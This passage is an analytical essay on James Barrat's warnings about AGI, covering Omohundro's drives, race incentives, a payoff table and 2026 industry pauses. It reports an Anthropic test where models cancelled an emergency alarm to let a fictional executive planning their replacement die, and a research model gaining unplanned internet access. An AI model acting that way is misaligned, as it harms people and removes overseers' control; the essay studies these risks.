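Barrat gave Smithsonian two other explanations. One was normalcy bias, the tendency not to react to a disaster, even one already under way, because life has been normal so far. The other was money. He said many AI makers had contracts with DARPA and didn't want to raise issues they considered political.

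Normalcy bias and the contracts could each explain how some builders behaved, but neither shows that the builders were wrong. Someone with normalcy bias and someone who has correctly concluded that there is no danger will both carry on as usual, so you can only tell them apart by their reasons. The contracts explain why a researcher might keep quiet in public, but that researcher may still be alarmed in private. Similarly, Barrat's interest in selling his book doesn't make his warnings false.

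Peter, of the Bayesian Investor Blog, made a similar complaint in his review of *Our Final Invention*. He called Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why so many people who claim to be AI experts disagree with him, and said that Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In Peter's experience, most critics had neglected one of the arguments for danger, but often they had already considered and rejected another step in the reasoning, and concluded that the neglected argument couldn't change the result.

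This describes Goertzel's way of arguing well, and it probably applies to others. Somebody who rejects a fast takeoff, for instance, has less reason to study how a machine would protect its goals, because they expect people to have years to notice a problem. Peter's example was whether an AGI would follow its instructions narrowly or work out what its makers meant. He could imagine either, and thought that people on both sides, including Barrat, chose the answer that suited their general view of the risk. Barrat did better with Kurzweil, whose argument he answered directly.

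His explanations also fit poorly with the rest of his Smithsonian interview, where he credited AI programmers with wanting to help, said that "a lot of A.I. makers are doing something" and pointed to the scientists who advised MIRI. He didn't think the whole field was in denial, so his explanations are best read as guesses about part of it.

### Do the machines have drives?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned the theory itself. He thought Barrat's book, which he discussed in the New Yorker in October 2013, made a strong case for being at least a little worried. But he called it "glib" to presume that a robot smart enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion without trying to acquire resources.

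Deep Blue is not a very good test of Omohundro's claim, which never covered such a machine. It evaluated chess moves and had no information about electricity or money, so it could not have planned to get more of either. Marcus allowed for this by adding that machines' goals might change as they got smarter. According to 33rd Square's (2013) summary of the article, he thought nobody could simply dismiss the risk of machines outwitting people in a battle for resources. But he was right that in 2013 the drives were a prediction that no existing machine could test.

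Barrat now thinks Omohundro's drives have been confirmed. He told WXXI that Omohundro had proved them mathematically, and that experiments by Anthropic and others showed AI exhibiting "all these traits". The mathematics describes an ideally rational agent, so it doesn't show how closely a real AI resembles one. The experiments are better evidence. Barrat described one in which an AI arranged for its maker to be gassed because he was planning to unplug it, though Barrat acknowledged that this had happened only "in a toy way".

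He seems to have meant a test that Anthropic published in June 2025, but he got an important detail wrong. The researchers invented the danger, and the AI only had to decide what to do about it. In the test, a fictional executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the AI could cancel the alarm that had gone out to the emergency services. Most of the models tested canceled it in at least some runs. The researchers called the setup extremely contrived.

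The result still counts against the idea that an AI will never harm people to avoid replacement. It gives much less support to "all these traits", because the story offered no extra money or computing power for the AI to seize. It is also unclear why the models did it. They may have worked out that they couldn't achieve their goals after being replaced, as Omohundro's theory predicts. Or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since the human writing they learn from includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Researchers need to know which explanation is right to predict what later models will do, but a model that acted for either reason would be dangerous if it controlled a real alarm.

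### What builders said by 2026

By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were spending far more than five minutes on the danger. Dawson told Barrat that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to spend most of their interviews on it. He also played a clip of OpenAI's Sam Altman telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that he did not think anyone had yet found a way to align "a super powerful system". According to Dawson, Altman put the risk of extinction at 2 percent and Amodei put it at about 25 percent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote more harshly in a Goodreads endorsement that people in the labs understand that they are putting the rest of society at risk, while the rest of society doesn't realise it.

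This is a big change in what builders say in public, but it isn't clear how many individuals changed their minds. Most of the people now running the leading labs are not among the builders Barrat wrote about in 2013. Goertzel is still optimistic, and Barrat told WXXI that Kurzweil was still "a big proponent of AI".

People have also started to question the motives of builders who sound worried. One listener wrote to the programme that AI chief executives were "snake oil salesmen" and that people should stop taking them at their word. Dawson took this to mean that they exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and raise the value of their companies. Some may well do so, but the argument has the same weakness as Barrat's point about the DARPA contracts, because a chief executive can also profit from a true warning.

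## Barrat's argument that economic incentives make AGI unstoppable

Barrat thought it would make little difference if builders did become alarmed. A company that expects to make a fortune from AGI, and expects a rival to build it anyway, has a reason to carry on even if its own staff are frightened. He made this case in pieces, partly in the book and partly in interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

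1. Human-level intelligence at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative product in history.
2. Companies and states would therefore each gain a great deal by getting it before their rivals.
3. They work in secret, so each of them assumes that somebody else is ahead.
4. So none of them stops, whatever they think of the danger.
5. So people will build AGI, and they will build it in haste.

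For the first premise, Barrat asked readers of Smithsonian magazine to imagine thousands of "PhD quality brains" working around the clock on drugs, cancer research and weapons. The premise depends on these brains being cheap. In his chapter on Good, Barrat quotes the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. Barrat's premise doesn't require ultraintelligence if the machine is cheap to copy. But if several companies sold cheap minds, competition would push the price down and most of the gain would go to the buyers, so a builder would make a fortune only by being first or one of very few.

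The second premise fits awkwardly with the rest of the book. In a passage on Goodreads, Barrat writes that the winner of the race won't take all, and will only be the first to confront something like the Busy Child. If he is right, the prize isn't worth having, and the race continues only because the racers don't believe him. People do race for things that turn out badly, so this isn't a contradiction. But it means the incentive depends partly on builders' beliefs, which can change.

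The third premise is the weakest. Barrat writes that "no one will know who is ahead, so everyone will assume someone else is", and in *A conversation with James Barrat* he pointed to "stealth companies" that hide their work to protect their intellectual property. But a developer who knows nothing about its rivals might just as well assume that they are behind. Secrecy also isn't necessary for a race. Companies now sell access to their models, so competitors can test them, and a company that sees it is slightly behind has a strong reason to hurry. Secrecy matters more to the fourth premise, because nobody can trust a rival's promise to stop without a way to check it.

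### Vinge's claim

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, made this argument before Barrat in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center. He argued that if people can create superhuman intelligence, they will, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. Advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages, he wrote, that outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first" (as reproduced on organism.earth). Good had come to a similar view by 1998. In the note that Barrat found in Blacksburg, he wrote that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

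Vinge was right that a ban in one country leaves the work to others. If every country enforced a ban, only cheats could continue, and their success would depend on how easily they could hide the work. In 1993 it was reasonable to imagine a small group doing the work on ordinary computers. The leading developers now use enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, although better methods could eventually allow developers to use smaller ones.

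People still make Vinge's argument about data centers. In 2026 New York state imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new ones. The newsletter Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* responded that such opposition would make data centers slower and more expensive to build, which would please Chinese AI firms. The moratorium is a small obstacle because it covers one state and companies can build elsewhere. But it came from outside the industry, and Barrat's five premises don't account for voters who get none of the profit.

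Barrat's economic argument contains a strong claim, that nobody can stop AGI, and a weaker one, that developers will rush it. In his review, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, Ronald Bailey attributes an even stronger claim to Barrat, that an AI like Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, is "practically inevitable". Barrat's own wording is often milder. In 2017 he cited a forecast by the consultants McKinsey that AI and automation would create $10 trillion to $25 trillion of value by 2025, and concluded that this "almost ensures it'll be developed with haste, not stewardship". The claim about haste is much easier to defend, since it requires only that delay costs money, not that every possible agreement to stop AGI would fail.

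### Software that writes software

Barrat had a better reason to think AGI would be hard to stop, which is that nobody has to decide to build it. *This Is What Happens When You Teach Machines the Power of Natural Selection*, an excerpt from the book in The Daily Beast, describes a series of products that each pay for themselves. It begins with faulty code, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found cost the American economy more than $60 billion a year. Omohundro's remedy was programs that notice and repair their own faults. Barrat calls self-improving software "a logical, even inevitable next step", and in 2017 he said the eventual aim was software that develops AI better than people can.

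One of his examples is genetic programming, which John Koza of Stanford University pioneered. A programmer describes a problem and the computer generates many small programs. It scores them by how close they come to solving it, discards the worst, swaps pieces of code among the best, adds a few random changes and repeats. Koza's programs independently reinvented 23 patented electronic components. One of these, a circuit that converts voltage to current, was more accurate than the human design, but nobody could explain why, and some of its parts seemed to do nothing.

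A manufacturer would probably buy that circuit. Customers often pay for results, which weakens the hope that they will insist on machines they understand. But people lose that $60 billion when software doesn't do what they wanted, so there is also money in making it reliable. Profit will probably push developers to fix the faults that customers notice, though it gives them much less reason to look for a fault that would appear only once, in a machine too powerful to switch off.

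The gradual steps also make a ban difficult in practice, since lawmakers would have to decide which useful improvement goes too far. Barrat draws a comparison with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He writes that it continues because customers keep paying chip makers to compete, not because it is a law of nature. The number rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 2.6 billion forty years later without anyone having to plan the whole increase. But progress that depends on customers and investors can also stop when they stop paying.

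### Barrat's proposals

If the strong claim were true, there would be little point in proposing ways to control the development of AGI. Barrat proposed two, a conference like the biologists' meeting at Asilomar and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both make sense if the danger is haste. They also fit with Vinge's qualification of his own claim. He thought people couldn't prevent superhuman intelligence but were free to "establish initial conditions", and a safety conference would be one way to do that.

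Asilomar is an encouraging precedent, though not a very close one. The biologists went on to produce gene therapy and modified crops, as far as anyone knows without a serious accident. But they met in 1975, a year before the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, was started, so there was hardly an industry to object. Barrat wanted AI researchers to show the same restraint even though they could be building what he called the "hottest commodity in history".

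The nuclear comparison has a different weakness. Barrat said on WXXI in 2026 that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without the IAEA's approval, but national regulators license the plants. The IAEA mainly inspects them to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and it has never had the power to stop the nuclear powers from building bombs. Still, Berke argued in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Barrat's book and two others, that deliberate cooperation, along with technical limits and safeguards, had kept the worst predictions about nuclear weapons from coming true. That is a precedent for managing a dangerous technology after several countries have it, which would be too late if Barrat is right about superintelligence.

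By 2026 he wanted much more than a conference. He told WXXI that he would "unplug it" if he were king, and that everything should stop until an inspectorate existed. A listener made essentially Vinge's argument, saying that China and Russia would continue, and that even if every nation signed a treaty, the intelligence services would carry on. The listener concluded that the best course was to build an AI to fight the others. Barrat answered that he hoped China wanted to survive too, and that both countries would cooperate once they were scared enough. He could not have given that answer if he still held the strong claim, though he also said it was "practically too late".

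### Two developers

An example with invented numbers shows when fear could be enough to stop a race. Two developers each choose whether to race for AGI or pause. If both pause, they get 4 points each. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, they get 5 each. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 10 instead of 4 if the other pauses, and 5 instead of nothing if the other races.

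Now suppose that if either developer races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that lowers each developer's payoff by 100. Each developer's expected payoff then falls by 100p unless both pause. The table sets p at 2 percent and 25 percent, the chances of extinction that Dawson attributed to Altman and Amodei.

| | No risk | Risk of 2% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 each | 4 each | 4 each |
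| One races alone | 10 and 0 | 8 and −2 | −15 and −25 |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each | −20 each |

At a 2 percent risk, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 3 each, instead of the 4 they would each get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with these numbers it arises at every risk between 1 and 6 percent. Barrat's argument describes this case well, since both developers would like to stop but each would do worse by stopping alone.

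If the chance of catastrophe (p) is above 6 percent, racing alone is worse than pausing together (10 − 100p is less than 4), so neither developer has a reason to break a mutual pause. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to stop alone, because it would still face the risk of catastrophe and would lose its share of the profits. At 25 percent, it would get −25 instead of −20.

The outcome then depends on trust. A developer that puts the risk at 25 percent should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 21 percent likely to pause. If it puts the risk at 10 percent, that threshold rises to about 56 percent. Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. If ten rivals each have a 90 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 percent.

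The illustration also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added more than 5 percentage points to the risk, perhaps because both would cut corners, that developer would do better to pause even while the other raced. Developers also act on the risk they believe in, so a builder who thinks AGI is safe, for any of the reasons Barrat's interviewees gave, is in the first column of the table and will race.

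### Can anyone harness the pressures?

In his Scientific American review of *Our Final Invention*, Baum accepted that economic and military pressures were pushing AI forward, but believed people could harness them. "After all, it's in no one's interest for humanity to get destroyed," he wrote. He thought a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares faster than people can follow, might be a reasonable place to start.

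Baum is right that the developers share an interest, but a shared interest isn't always enough. At a risk of 2 percent, both developers would be better off if both paused, but they race anyway. A real company also keeps most of its profits but would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, since most of the victims would be other people.

"Harnessing" could mean changing the incentive to race. In the illustration, a penalty of 7 for any developer that races would make pausing the better choice whatever the other did. This is a good answer to the strong claim because it works even if the developers don't believe in the danger or trust each other. But it requires an authority that can detect racing and punish both developers. A government can do this within one country, but the United States and China are themselves competitors, and their governments would need to agree before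 anyone could impose the penalty.

Developers who see no danger would also lobby against regulation, because they prefer a payoff of 5 each to 4 each. Barrat told WXXI that "the rich guys have bought the regulators". His only evidence was the lack of regulation from Congress, but you would expect developers to try to buy regulators if his argument is right.

### Google, Norvig and DeepMind

Incentives are a poor guide to what a particular company is doing at a given time. Norvig, Google's director of research, told Barrat that Google had no AGI project, and Barrat didn't believe him. Berke complained that Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from the secrecy of large companies like Google. In his review of *Our Final Invention*, Peter thought the obvious conclusion was that Google wanted AGI but didn't believe it had the skill to do useful work on it yet. That belief would have been sensible,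 given how often earlier attempts had failed.

Peter's objection is logically correct. Many companies would like a cure for cancer but have no project to find one. But Barrat guessed well about where Google was heading. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012, and Norvig praised his "ambitious, long-term thinking". In January 2014, a few months after the book came out, Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had been speaking publicly about ways to build AGI since 2010, according to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*.

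The purchase doesn't show that Norvig misled Barrat. A company that wants AGI but lacks the skill to build it has good reason to buy another company that may have that skill, so Peter's explanation fits the purchase at least as well. The incentive was real, and Barrat's only mistake was to think it must already have produced a secret project.

DeepMind's sale to Google is also a small test of whether builders can attach safety conditions to the money. Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board after the purchase, a decision praised by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. A comment on the LessWrong forum, under *Huffington Post article on DeepMind requested AI ethics*, credited DeepMind's Shane Legg, Tallinn and others with using the sale to bring Friendly AI to Google's attention. According to the writer Andrew Smith, DeepMind had also insisted that nobody use its technology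 for weapons or surveillance. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, apparently called off later attempts to formalise and extend that agreement. Smith also cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind had tried and failed to win autonomy. So the founders could obtain promises as part of the sale, but had much less power to extend them afterwards.

### Events up to late 2026

Barrat told WXXI in May 2026 that he had got one thing "really wrong". He had expected the National Security Agency or another part of the government to reach AGI before private companies, because it had a secret budget of about $50 billion. That self-criticism was a little harsh, since he had told Smithsonian when the book was new that profit was the main motive for the race, and had listed Google and IBM first. If anything, he had underestimated the first premise. But the lead taken by companies also weakens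 the strong claim, because they depend on investors, customers, permission to build data centers and staff who are free to complain, whereas a secret agency with its own budget would have been very difficult to stop.

In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. At 5 percent interest, $300 billion of debt would cost them $15 billion a year, whether or not they trained another model. This makes a long pause expensive, which supports Barrat's view that developers will hurry. But borrowing also gives lenders the power to slow the work. The Bank warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. If those profits don't arrive, funding could run out even if no one has decided that AGI is dangerous.

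The best evidence for Barrat's fourth premise is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the company's critics cited this decision against it. A developer that pauses alone gets the worst result in every column of the table, so a promise to do so was unsurprisingly short-lived. But the decision is weak evidence of whether companies would keep a promise that also bound their rivals.

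More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for something closer to that in July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not itself slow development, but it shows that many people inside the race would like a way out. Under any agreement, rivals would need such tools to check on each other.

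In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses refute the claim that "no one stops", taken literally. But a company can pause for eleven days and still stay in the race, and OpenAI resumed training once it had changed its precautions. The pauses are much better evidence that a company will stop to fix a fault than that it will give up a lead.

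Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would directly address haste by allowing only about four to six such steps a year. It would not stop AGI, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, but Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would be using regulation for their own benefit. That suspicion is reasonable, because expensive rules can protect large companies from small competitors, but it also means that the leading AI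 companies can ask for regulation and still not get it.

Later that month Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This challenges the strong claim more directly than Amodei's plan does, because it allows for stopping for good. But so far it is only a proposal, and it would depend on a measure competitors could trust. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at practical work, so rivals who saw that it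 was within the limit might not know whether the race had stopped.
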